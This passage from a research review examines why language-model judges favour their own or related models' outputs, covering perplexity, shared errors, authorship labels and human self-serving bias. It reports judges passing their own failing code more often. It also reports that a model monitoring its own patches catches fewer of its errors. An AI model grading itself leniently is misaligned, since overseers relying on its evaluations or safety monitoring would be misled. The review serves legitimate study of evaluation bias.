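*Who Judges Matters* explicitly states that this result does not prove that familiarity causes 61 percent of family preference. Adding a variable to this kind of regression can change the coefficient of an existing variable, even if the new variable does not explain the old one's effect. More importantly, familiarity and favor may have a common cause, in which case they would occur together without familiarity producing the favor. For example, if two models have learned to begin every answer with a short summary, each will find the other's opening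 easy to predict and will also consider it a good way to begin.

A proper experiment would change how predictable an answer is to the judge while keeping its quality the same. Researchers could rewrite an answer in several equally good ways, measure the judge's perplexity for each version, and check whether its verdict changes with perplexity. This is hard because rewriting an answer usually changes its quality at least slightly, a problem Zheng and colleagues also raised in 2023.

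### Self-preference among the most predictable outputs

If familiarity fully explains self-preference, a judge should treat its own text like other text it finds equally predictable. Pombal and colleagues tested this with nine open judges. For each judge, they sorted the outputs of all twelve models into four equal groups by how predictable the judge found them, then calculated the self-preference ratio within each group. A ratio of 1 again means the judge shows no extra leniency toward its own failures.

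Only the results for the most predictable quarter are reliable, because a judge's own outputs rarely fall into the other three. The middle column below is a plain average of the nine judges' ordinary ratios. It is only roughly comparable to the last column, where the researchers pooled the judges differently.

| Test | Average ratio, all outputs | Ratio in the most predictable quarter (95 percent interval) |
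|---|---|---|
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 1.79 | 1.48 (1.10 to 2.61) |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 0.99 | 1.03 (1.01 to 1.06) |
| Simple instructions (IFEval) | 1.11 | 0.94 (0.89 to 1.03) |

Pombal and colleagues take the results on code and medical conversations as evidence against the familiarity account. The code result is the stronger evidence. Even among highly predictable programs, the judges were about one and a half times as likely to pass a failing program if they had written it. The medical result, from HealthBench, is weaker because the excess is only 3 percent and the reference verdicts come from a vote among models. On IFEval, the self-preference disappeared, as the familiarity account predicts.

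Sorting outputs into quarters is also a coarse way to match them. A judge's own programs may be the most predictable ones even within the most predictable quarter, so some of the 1.48 could still come from familiarity. The test would be more convincing if it paired each of the judge's outputs with another model's output of nearly the same perplexity. The researchers also needed the models' internal probabilities, so they left out GPT-5 and the Claude models, which meant that, as in the 2024 study, the judge with the strongest self-preference was not tested.

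Evidence from judging in several languages also suggests that familiarity only partly explains judges' preferences. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, had judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to multiple-choice questions, with one answer in English and the other in a different language. Most judges leaned toward the English answer. Since models see far more English in training, they may simply prefer familiar text.

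Zhou and colleagues compared the strength of each preference with the difference in perplexity for M-Prometheus-14B, a model built for multilingual judging. The correlation was between −0.3 and −0.4, so the judge tended to prefer answers with lower perplexity, but perplexity accounted for only about 9 to 16 percent of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was still more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English. They conclude that perplexity cannot fully explain the preference for English. Their experiment doesn't involve any judge's own text, but it shows that a judge can favor a kind of text for reasons other than perplexity.

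### Shared mistakes and shared standards

A judge may also favor an answer because it agrees with the content, like the model that got 54 for 7 × 8 both when it answered and when it graded. A commenter discussing the paper by Panickssery and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that the same would happen if one person answered and graded on different days.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. The correct answer to a hard question is B. Model 1 answers B 30 percent of the time, C 60 percent and D 10 percent. Model 2 also answers B 30 percent of the time, but it answers C 20 percent and D 50 percent. As the judge, Model 1 solves the question again and accepts any answer that matches its new one.

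- When Model 1's earlier answer was wrong, the judge accepts it with probability (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.7, or 53 percent.
- When Model 2's answer was wrong, the judge accepts it with probability (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) / 0.7, or 24 percent.

The judge is more than twice as likely to accept its own wrong answer as the other model's, although it has no information about who wrote either answer and its verdict does not depend on style. A third model that makes the same mistakes as Model 1 would get the same benefit.

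*Who Judges Matters* cites Goel and colleagues (2025) for the finding that judges favor functionally similar models, which tend to give the same responses to the same questions, whoever developed them. The technology news site The Decoder describes the measure they used, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), as the similarity between two models' errors after discounting the agreement expected by chance. Judges tended to favor the models whose errors resembled their own.

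Models from different developers can also make some of the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues looked at 1,850 verdicts on software tests that all twelve models' programs had failed. The correct verdict was always "fail", so any agreement beyond chance among the judges had to come from passing the same faulty programs. Five judges from five families had an alpha of 0.15, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance. On IFEval, alpha was 0.31, but from only 60 verdicts. Shared mistakes could cause family preference only if they overlapped more within families than between them, which these figures don't measure.

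Shared mistakes cannot fully explain the preference either. Three large models in the tests by Roytburg and colleagues still favored their own answers over other answers with the same wrong conclusion. The remaining preference could come from shared standards, as in the example of the blue items, where GPT-4 seems to have valued the same caveat as a writer and as a judge. It could also come from familiarity, which is hard to separate from shared standards because a model can easily predict text that follows its own standards.

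### Relatives sometimes benefit as much as the judge itself

If judges favored their own outputs mainly because they wrote them, they should favor those outputs much more than outputs from other models in their family. Pombal and colleagues also calculated each judge's ratio using the failures of other models in its family instead of its own.

| Judge, on code | Ratio for its own failures | Ratio for its relatives' failures |
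|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 11.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The figures for the two Claude models are nearly equal. GPT-OSS 120B was even more lenient toward GPT-5's failures than toward its own, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. Explanations based on shared mistakes or familiar text fit this result well. Self-recognition fits only if GPT-OSS often mistook GPT-5's code for its own. Both OpenAI ratios may again partly reflect failures that were harder to spot.

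Some judges do not favor models from their own family. On HealthBench, both Llama 4 judges were stricter with each other's failures than with those of unrelated models, with ratios of 0.7 and 0.8, and the Claude judges were slightly stricter with each other's failures, at about 0.9. Judges from the same family can also differ, as when Gemma 3 4B gave two larger models in its family 8.5 and 5.8 extra points out of 100, while Gemma 3 12B marked Gemma 3 27B down by 2.4.

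Family preference also appears in studies that rely on human labels. *PRIMEAPE* reports it for Claude Sonnet 4, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues detected it after adjusting for human scores.

### What image captions add about families

Models in the same "family" usually share a developer, but the preference may depend on which data and components they share. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* offers some evidence, because the twelve image-reading models it covers are related in several ways. Each model wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images, then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human captions as a reference and once without, for a total of about 1.3 million scores.

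The researchers averaged the scores for each combination of judge and author, then standardized them twice. The first step puts strict and lenient judges on the same scale. The second measures how many standard deviations each judge's score for an author's captions lies above or below the average of all twelve judges. All twelve models gave their own captions standardized scores above zero, with and without references.

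These figures measure how unusual a judge's score is, not how many points an author gains. If eleven judges agree closely, a small difference is enough to give the twelfth an extreme value. The highest possible value with twelve judges is about 3.3, and InternVL2.5-8B reached 3.02 for its own captions. One extreme judge can also distort the results for the others. LLaVA-1.5 scored Qwen2.5-VL's captions so low that Qwen's value for its own captions was only 0.49, compared with 0.93 when LLaVA-1.5 was excluded.

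Four of the models came from different developers but were built on Qwen language models. Of the twelve scores they gave each other, nine were positive. Nine was the second-highest count among all 495 possible groups of four from the twelve models. A shared base model therefore seems to matter even when the developers differ, though the comparison does not measure which part of the models is responsible.

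LLaVA-1.5 favored its two successors, by 1.40 and 1.30 standard deviations. LLaVA-NeXT reuses the component of LLaVA-1.5 that connects images to text and some of its training data. LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on image descriptions written by a LLaVA-NeXT model, so preference leakage may also contribute. The researchers suggest that these overlaps are the likely cause, but did not test them separately.

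GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favored each other's captions, although they come from competing developers. The researchers think the two models may share training data or have similar standards for a good answer. Outsiders cannot check either explanation because OpenAI does not disclose GPT-4o's training data. A study that groups models by developer would treat the two as unrelated and use each as a neutral baseline for the other, so it would underestimate how much both judges favor familiar models.

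## What judges do when told or shown that a text is theirs

The most direct way to test whether authorship itself sways a judge is to keep the text the same and change only its apparent author. If the same text scores higher when it is labeled as the judge's own, its quality, style and mistakes cannot explain the difference.

When a judge is told or shown that a text is its own, the test measures how the judge uses that information, but not whether it works out the author of an unlabeled text.

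### Swapped names on news summaries

Panickssery and colleagues included an early version of this test in their 2024 work on summaries. They again asked the judges which of two summaries they preferred, this time with a note in parentheses after each summary naming its source. One run gave the correct names and another swapped them. The scores below again give each judge's confidence in the summary it actually wrote.

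| Judge and articles | No names | Correct names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSUM | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4, CNN | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2, XSUM | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2, CNN | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, GPT-4's score fell from 0.73 to 0.32 when the names were swapped. That is close to the 0.27 it would have scored if it had followed only the names. If it had followed only the text, the score would have stayed at 0.73. On CNN, GPT-4 behaved almost as if the names were not there. XSUM summaries are single sentences, so they may have given GPT-4 less to choose between.

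Adding names sharply raised Llama 2's preference for its own summaries, even when the names credited those summaries to someone else. A preference for text labeled as its own cannot explain this increase, and Panickssery and colleagues offer no explanation. Something else about the prompt or the scoring may have changed.

The test also used real model names, so GPT-4 may prefer a summary labeled as GPT-4's either because the label is its own name or because text about GPT-4 usually describes it as a strong model.

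### Story ideas without a writing style

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) describes an experiment that removed both the names and the writing style. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the same pool of 200 story constraints, each a single sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. In each of 30 runs, each model picked the 20 constraints it judged most useful for a single story. The models made 300 selections in total and wrote no stories.

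The selections still differ by model. A simple program compared each selection with the five most similar ones and named the right model 50.7 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing. A judge could therefore in principle recognize its own selections from the choices it made, but not from the prose, since it wrote none of it.

All ten models then scored every selection three times without labels, from 1 to 7 on four qualities:

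- originality
- coherence, meaning that the constraints can share one story
- dimensionality, meaning that they depend on each other
- tellability, meaning that the story would be worth telling

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections the higher average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. To remove such differences in quality, Chae and colleagues fitted the equation

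score = β₀ + β·(1 if the judge made the selection, otherwise 0) + judge + selector + selection

The last three terms account for how strict the judge is, how good the selecting model's choices usually are, and anything specific to the individual selection. β then measures the extra credit a judge gives its own selections.

With all ten judges, β was 0.18 points. Two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, put at least 81 percent of their scores for each quality on two neighboring values, so they hardly distinguished between selections. Without these two, β fell to 0.003, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

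When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let the bias differ between them, the average bias was 0.18 points, which was no longer clearly above zero, and the standard deviation between judges was 0.41 points. The ten judges have no shared tendency to favor themselves on this task, but some of them may still do so, because opposite biases can cancel out in an average.

Chae and colleagues also count the result against the familiarity account, because a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But the judge saw ready-made sentences in random order, so its own selection may have been no easier to predict, token by token, than anyone else's. The result is harder to reconcile with shared standards than with familiarity, since one would expect a model to approve of constraints it had picked as the most useful, although the four qualities the judges had to score may differ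 from what is useful for writing a story.

### "Your own selection"

For the label test, Chae and colleagues matched 40 pairs of selections for each judge, with one selection in each pair by the judge and the other by another model. The judge had given both nearly the same scores when it saw them without labels. It then rescored each selection separately, once with an opening that described it as "your own selection" and once with an opening that credited it to "another language model". Each label was true for half of the selections.

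Judges scored selections about 0.43 points higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label, and the real author made no detectable difference. Under the "own" label, the judges' own selections averaged 4.92 points and those of other models averaged 4.91. Under the "other" label, the averages were 4.50 and 4.48. The label's effect ranged from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for dimensionality.

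All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Comparing these scores with the unlabeled ones shows where the gap came from, and here the judges differ:

| Judge | Change under "own" label | Change under "other" label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
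| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Six judges followed the pattern of the first three rows, with a gain under one label and a loss under the other. Without labels, Grok 4.3 had scored its own selections 0.67 points lower than those of other models, so a judge can respond to an "own" label even if it doesn't favor its own work when no label is present.

Chae and colleagues repeated the label test on research proposals. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not a judge, rewrote them all in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The label may have made proposals seem bolder, and bold proposals often look harder to carry out. Simple favoritism would presumably have raised feasibility too.

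### Work in the judge's own turn

A chat alternates between the user's turns and the model's turns, so the place where a text stands also implies who wrote it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, used this to test ten models. In one experiment, the models wrote patches, which are changes to a program's code, for real software problems from a collection called SWE-bench. Running the software's tests showed whether a patch worked. The model also rated its own patch for correctness in three settings:

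- In a new conversation, the user presents the patch.
- The patch stands in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- The model writes the patch and rates it in the same reply.

To measure how well the ratings separate working patches from failing ones, Khullar and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one passing and one failing patch at random. Then

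AUROC = P(the passing patch has the higher rating) + ½·P(the ratings are equal)

A perfect rater scores 1, and a rater that guesses scores 0.5. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, it scored 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in its earlier turn, and 0.89 when the patch and rating were in the same reply. If a tie counts as half an error, GPT-5 would misorder about 1 in 100 pairs of patches in the first setting, 8 in the second and 11 in the third.

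AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. An equal rise for all patches would not have lowered it, because their order would have stayed the same. Ratings for working patches may have risen less because they were already close to the top of the scale, but the model still became worse at finding its own errors. More room for reasoning did not reliably help Claude Sonnet 4, the model on which Khullar and colleagues tested it.

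The text's position was not enough by itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as though they were its own earlier output, its AUROC remained at 0.99. In the other model pairings, too, the rise was largest when the rater had actually written the text. Khullar and colleagues infer that a model somehow recognizes its own answer. Familiarity could produce the same pattern, because a patch the model would probably have written fits its side of the conversation, while another model's patch may not.

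They conclude more generally that models monitoring their own actions for safety can be less reliable than tests on other models' actions suggest.

Telling the model outright who wrote a text had much less effect. Khullar and colleagues presented patches in a new conversation and either told the model that it had written them, told it that another model had, or didn't mention an author. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within 0.5 points of each other on a 10-point scale. The real author mattered in this experiment and the label hardly did, which looks like the reverse of Chae and colleagues' finding that only the label mattered.

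### When the label is a brand

Labels that use real model names also bring in the models' reputations. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write one short blog post for each of ten titles. The three models then voted for the best post on each title, with the posts unlabeled, labeled with the correct names, and labeled with two different sets of false names.

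The table shows the percentage of each judge's votes that went to its own posts. A judge with no preference would give them 33%.

| Judge | No name | Correct name | False name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0 | 44.7 | 25.8 as "Gemini" |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 60.0 | 54.2 as "ChatGPT", 18.5 as "Gemini" |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3 | 11.3 | 51.4 as "Claude" |

Gemini stopped voting for most of its own posts when they were labeled "Gemini" and voted for them again when they were labeled "Claude". This is the opposite of what we would expect if judges favored their own names. The other two judges also marked down anything labeled "Gemini", so all three seem to have associated the name with lower quality.

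When Claude's posts carried its name, Claude's votes for them rose by 13.3 percentage points and GPT-4o's rose by 11. Only the difference, about 2 points, could be due to Claude favoring itself rather than to the name's reputation.

When Saraf and colleagues put false labels on posts, Gemini gave 51.4 percent of its votes to posts it had written that were labeled "Claude", and Claude gave 54.2 percent to posts it had written that were labeled "ChatGPT". They write that the judges favored posts they believed to be their own, but these two results, which are among their main examples, don't fit that reading.

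The study is small, with ten titles and no significance tests, so its exact figures deserve little trust. The "Gemini" effect is hard to dismiss, though, because it is large and appears with every judge. Because of this effect, the 2024 label swap alone cannot show that GPT-4 favored itself.

An experimenter can hold reputation fixed by changing what the judge is told about itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) does this to test models' preferences among companies and their chief executives, using a line in the system instructions that gives the model a true or false identity. In a grading test, an experimenter could tell Gemini that it is Claude. If Gemini's support for texts labeled "Claude" then rose, reputation could not explain the rise, because the label would not have changed.

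### Real names and newer judges

Reputations may have changed since 2025. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) used an easily overlooked cue to test GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, starting on October 27, 2026. He asked each judge to rate a document's writing from 0 to 10 and changed only the filename, which ended, for example, in "from_Claude" or "from_Sergey", or had no such ending.

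The experimenter first used four texts he had written without help from a language model. Labeling a text with the name of the judge's own model family, instead of a competitor's name, changed the average score by −0.04 for Sol, −0.10 for Sonnet and +0.05 for Argon. These averages are small, but the effect differed widely between texts. Sonnet scored one text 0.56 points lower under "Claude" than under its competitors' names, and another 0.75 points higher.

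Popov then had models from the three families write 90 texts on 30 topics. This allowed him to measure self-preference with and without names:

| Judge | Extra points for its own family's texts, neutral filename | Extra points when those texts carry its own family's name instead of a competitor's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

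The first column adjusts for each judge's strictness and for the quality of each family's writing. Sol's and Argon's scores depended far more on what they found in the text than on the name attached to it. Sonnet's gain of 0.02 is not statistically significant. Argon's gain could again include reputation as well as self-preference, although the "Gemini" label's low standing in 2025 would suggest a loss instead.

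Ansari and colleagues reached a similar result with medical answers, where all eight judges had favored their own work when no names were shown. For 200 of the questions, they had the judges rank the answers again with the author's name on each one. The average bias fell from 1.24 to 1.15 positions, or by about 8 percent (change −0.094, 95 percent confidence interval −0.148 to −0.040). Gemini 3.1 Pro's bias fell most, by 0.24, but after correction for multiple tests only Claude Opus 5's drop of 0.11 remained significant.

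This measure is less affected by reputation than the votes in Saraf and colleagues' study, because the seven outside judges saw the same names as the model judging its own answer. If the name "Claude Opus 5" impressed all eight judges equally, that model's answer would rise in every ranking. The measured bias would not change, because it is the gap between where the model ranked its own answer and where the others ranked it.

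Ansari and colleagues conclude that judges respond mainly to style, formatting or reasoning habits in the answers. Their test supports the weaker claim that most of the bias doesn't depend on a visible name. It doesn't rule out that the judges had already recognized their own answers, in which case the names would have given them no new information.

### Why the results differ

The studies use different scales, so it helps to express each change as a share of the range available to the judge.

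| Study | What the judge evaluated | Authorship cue | Change | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | Story constraints | "Your own" or "another language model" | +0.43 points | 7% |
| Chae and colleagues | Research proposals | Similar anonymous wording | +0.20 points | 2% |
| Khullar and colleagues | Code patches | Statement about the author | Typically within 0.5 points | Up to about 5% |
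| Popov | Essays and reports | Family name in the filename | +0.02 to +0.16 points | Below 2% |
| Ansari and colleagues | Medical answers | Names on all eight answers | −0.09 positions | −1% |

On this view, the disagreement between Chae and Khullar is partly a difference in emphasis. Chae and colleagues tested whether a label has any effect, and with 4,800 ratings they could detect a modest one. Khullar and colleagues compared the effect of a statement of authorship with the much larger shift they saw when the patch appeared in the model's own turn, so the statement's effect looked weak.

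The task probably explains some of the remaining difference. A set of story constraints has no correct score, and the judge cannot easily tell who chose it, so the label may be the most informative part of the prompt. A patch, by contrast, contains code that the judge can check. In the story experiment, the label affected coherence least, and a judge can assess coherence by looking for contradictions. Saraf and colleagues similarly found that ratings of informativeness changed with the label while ratings of conciseness stayed stable. Tellability fits this explanation less well, because it is as much a matter of taste as originality, but the label moved its ratings by only 0.32 points.

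The wording also matters, because "your own selection" directly identifies the judge as the author, while "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the judge has learned that this is its name. It may not have, since a model is trained before its release.

A judge that reads "another language model" learns that a machine made the selection, as well as that the judge itself did not. Popov's judges scored texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under the names of language models than under the names of people. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Marioriyad and colleagues in which judges preferred texts credited to experts or other people over texts credited to language models. Some of the gap in the story experiment could therefore be a penalty for machine work. GPT-5.5's scores fit this explanation, since they fell by 0.34 points under the "other" label and did not rise under the "own" label. Claude Opus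 4.7's scores do not fit it, because they changed only by rising under the "own" label. A third label that credited the selection to a person would help separate a penalty for machine work from a preference for the judge's own work.

The effect of the response format is harder to assess. A judge that scores one item at a time can add half a point to its own answer without changing any other score. In a strict ranking of eight answers, its own answer can rise only by overtaking another, so a small shift may leave the order unchanged. But a forced choice can magnify a small shift when the candidates are close. In Saraf and colleagues' experiment, false names moved the votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points but the quality ratings by no more than 12.

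Because the studies differ in task, wording and format, they cannot show how much each contributes. Popov changed only how the text reached the judge, using a single essay and Claude as the judge. When he sent the essay and its filename through an outside service as part of the prompt, the "Claude" label raised the average score from 3.56 to 4.25. When he ran the same text through Claude's own software, the label made no difference (5.57 and 5.58). When Claude opened the essay as an uploaded file, the label lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. With only one essay, this is weak evidence that the label's effect depends on how the text reaches the judge.

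## How far this resembles human self-serving bias

Many language-model judges score work slightly higher when the prompt labels it as their own. People do something similar, and Zheng and colleagues were thinking of human behavior when they named the effect in 2023. But psychologists use "self-serving bias" for two different findings, and a judge could show one without the other.

### Credit, blame and fairness

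People tend to credit success to their own ability or effort and to blame failure on luck or an unfair task. In a typical experiment, participants work on a task, the experimenter tells each of them at random that they did well or badly, and they rate how much their ability affected the result. Both groups are equally able on average, so any difference between their ratings comes from the feedback.

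Dale Miller and Michael Ross reviewed such experiments in *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality* (1975). They found some evidence that people take credit for success, but little evidence that they deny blame for failure. They also doubted that a wish to look good was needed to explain the results. People usually expect to succeed, and they accept responsibility more readily for results they expected. A student who has passed nine exams and fails the tenth has some reason to suspect the tenth exam, even if she doesn't care what anyone thinks of her. People also see the link between effort and results more easily when their performance improves than when it stays poor, and they misjudge how much control they have.

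The second finding is about fairness. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), by Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, describes the best-known experiment. They and their colleagues used a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. In each pair, one participant played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and then bargained over a settlement for real money. Delay cost them money, and if they failed to agree, a judge's award settled the case. Before bargaining, each participant privately guessed the judge's award, with a bonus for coming within $5,000, and named a fair settlement.

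The motorcyclists' guesses were $14,527 higher on average than the drivers', and their idea of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. Roles were assigned at random, so the roles alone produced these gaps.

In a later version, some pairs learned their roles only after reading the case. Their guesses differed by $6,936, compared with $18,555 for pairs who knew their roles from the start. Of these pairs, 6 percent of those who learned their roles late failed to settle, compared with 28 percent of the others. Much of the bias therefore seems to arise while people read the evidence.

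### Bias without dishonesty

The participants were probably not lying, since their guesses were private and accurate guesses earned money. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Ziva Kunda, 1990) explains how an honest person can arrive at a convenient belief. It distinguishes wanting the right answer from wanting a particular answer. Wanting a particular answer affects which memories people search, which rules they apply and how carefully they check the result. They still can't believe whatever they like, because they need a case that would seem reasonable to an outsider, but they feel objective once they have built one.

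In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Don Moore and colleagues apply this idea to auditors, who inspect the accounts of the companies that hire them. They worry less about deliberate corruption than about bias the auditor doesn't notice. An auditor who hopes to keep a client may read unclear accounts generously and still feel independent, and each small concession makes the next one easier. Penalties for fraud do little against this kind of bias, so they argue for removing the conflict of interest itself.

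### Two human effects that need no stake

Two other human effects may resemble the bias in language-model judges more closely, because neither depends on having something to gain. One is a preference for familiar things. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), Robert Zajonc showed people invented words and unfamiliar characters up to 25 times each. The more often people had seen a word or character, the more favorably they rated it.

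People can prefer something they have seen before without recognizing it. In a 1980 experiment, William Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc flashed irregular shapes for about a thousandth of a second, then showed participants pairs of one old shape and one new one. Participants identified the old shape 48 percent of the time, no better than guessing, but preferred it 60 percent of the time.

Zajonc's finding closely resembles the proposal that judges favor text they find easy to predict, whether or not they can tell who wrote it. However, Zajonc's participants had already seen the shapes they preferred, whereas a judge may never have processed the text it is evaluating. The text is familiar to the judge because it would have generated something similar.

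The other effect is that people judge an argument more critically when they think it is someone else's. For *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues had people solve logic problems and justify their answers. The participants then evaluated arguments about the same problems that were presented as other people's, but one was their own. Among those who did not notice the switch, 56 percent rejected their own argument in one experiment and 58 percent in another. They rejected it more often when it was wrong, so the extra scrutiny made them better at telling good arguments from bad.

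Models may have a similar weakness. In a 2025 study by Tsui and colleagues, cited by Khullar and colleagues, models corrected errors from outside sources but not identical errors in their own outputs. Consistent with this, Khullar and colleagues found that GPT-5 judged its code patches less accurately when they appeared in its own turn.

### Models explain success and failure

Some researchers have given models the classic human tests. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 human biases, with 1,000 tests for each bias. The test for self-serving bias puts the model in a manager's role and tells it that it completed a task or that it failed. The model then rates on a seven-point scale how far internal factors explain its performance. The score is

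score = (rating after success − rating after failure) / (the higher of the two ratings)

A model that answers 6 after success and 3 after failure scores 0.5. A score of zero means no difference, and a negative score means the model took more responsibility for failure than for success. GPT-4o averaged 0.59, the score for answering 7 after every success and just under 3 after every failure. It was probably an extreme case. Self-serving bias is twelfth in a list that seems to run from the strongest average bias to the weakest, and the tenth entry averages 0.24 across the models, so the average for self-serving bias is probably no higher than that.

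The test doesn't include explanations of anyone else's success or failure for comparison. GPT-4o might explain a colleague's results the same way if it has learned that success usually takes skill and that failure often has outside causes. That would be a general belief about work rather than a self-serving one. The model also hadn't done the task, so it was completing a story about a manager.

Two other tests in the collection come closer to what a judge does. In one, the model reads about a past decision and evidence that it was wrong, then states how willing it is to change course. The decision is described as either the model's own or another person's. In the other, the model evaluates a proposal from its own team or from outside. GPT-4o scored 0.12 on the first test and 0.05 on the second, so it showed little bias based on whose work it was evaluating.

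In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested models on outcomes the models had helped to cause. Two players each choose one of nine positions, where bolder positions bring more reward and a higher risk of capture by a predator. The pair ends up at the midpoint of the two choices and shares the gain or loss equally. After each round, both players state how much of the credit or blame belongs to them. The researchers compared 764 people with 800 agents, all copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B prompted to be cautious, neutral or bold.

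On a scale from 0 to 1, people claimed 0.081 more credit for shared successes than blame for shared failures. The agents claimed 0.031 more, a clear difference but less than half the size of the human one.

The agents seem less human in the details than on average. Both people and agents took more responsibility when they had chosen a bolder position than their partner. In people, this link was stronger after a capture (a slope of 0.066) than after a success (0.042), so bold players accepted blame and cautious ones shifted it to their partners. The agents showed the opposite pattern, with a slope of 0.036 after a capture and 0.049 after a success.

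People who gave more weight to their partner's payoff when choosing a position showed less of the bias, with a correlation of −0.25. The agents' correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to −0.04 once the researchers adjusted for the distance between the partners' choices. The bias in people therefore seems to be part of a wider tendency to put themselves first, while in the agents it looks more like a habit of answering the credit question in a certain way. However, the study covers only one model, and its assigned personalities may have made its behavior more rigid than usual.

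### Models divide goods with a share for themselves

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) tested the other kind of self-serving bias. They asked four models for the fairest way to divide several items among three people, given how much each person valued each item. The model was an outsider in some versions and played one of the three people in others. Each model answered each version 100 times.

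The table compares the models' most common answers to two such problems. The first number in each cell is the value a person received when the model was an outsider, and the second is the value the same person received when the model played that person. Each person values all the items together at 100.

| Model | Problem 1, second person | Problem 1, third person | Problem 2, second person | Problem 2, third person |
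|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93 → 48 | 20 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 52 → 97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93 → 93 | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 | 97 → 97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48 → 48 | 43 → 23 | 60 → 40 | 52 → 54 |
| GPT-4o | 48 → 48 | 43 → 52 | 60 → 20 | 52 → 54 |

The model gave itself more in three of the 16 cases and less in four. The other nine are effectively unchanged, including two that moved from 52 to 54 because the same item had slightly different values. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer in the third column is almost the reverse of self-serving. In 88 percent of its answers, it gave itself one item worth 40 and left unassigned another that was worth 20 to it and at most 4 to anyone else.

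Hosseini and Khanna conclude that taking part changed every model's answers, sometimes in the model's favor and sometimes against it. Some of these changes may instead come from the order in which the items or people were listed. The versions of the second problem in which the model takes part also change that order, and changing the order alone cut the share of a model's most common answer by as much as 73 percentage points.

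The human answers, from a 2007 study by Herreiner and Puppe, show no clear bias either. On the second problem, 28 percent of people chose the division that gave the second person 60 when they were outsiders, and 34 percent chose it when they were that person. The difference is not statistically significant. The lawsuit left far more room for bias because participants had to interpret testimony, whereas here they were given the value of every item.

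All four models date from 2024, and no rerun of either classic test on the leading models of 2026 has come to light.

### A stake in the outcome

The people in the lawsuit experiment stood to win or lose money, and an auditor can lose a client. A language-model judge gains nothing from an ordinary verdict. It receives no payment, and its next conversation starts with no record of the verdict unless the developer stores it. The developer may profit if its model ranks first on a leaderboard, but there is no evidence that this affects the verdict.

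A researcher could test whether having a stake in the verdict matters by keeping the texts the same and changing only the consequences. For example, the researcher could tell the judge that the developer will withdraw the losing model, or that the verdict will have no effect. No such test has been found. Even a positive result would be hard to interpret, because a model that has learned from human writing may produce what a threatened person would write. Training a model on its own verdicts is a special case, because the verdicts then do change the model.

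### Favor because it is one's own

Random assignment makes the lawsuit experiment convincing. Some participants probably distrusted motorcyclists and others distrusted drivers, but chance spread these opinions evenly across the two roles, so a difference between the roles had to come from being assigned a side.

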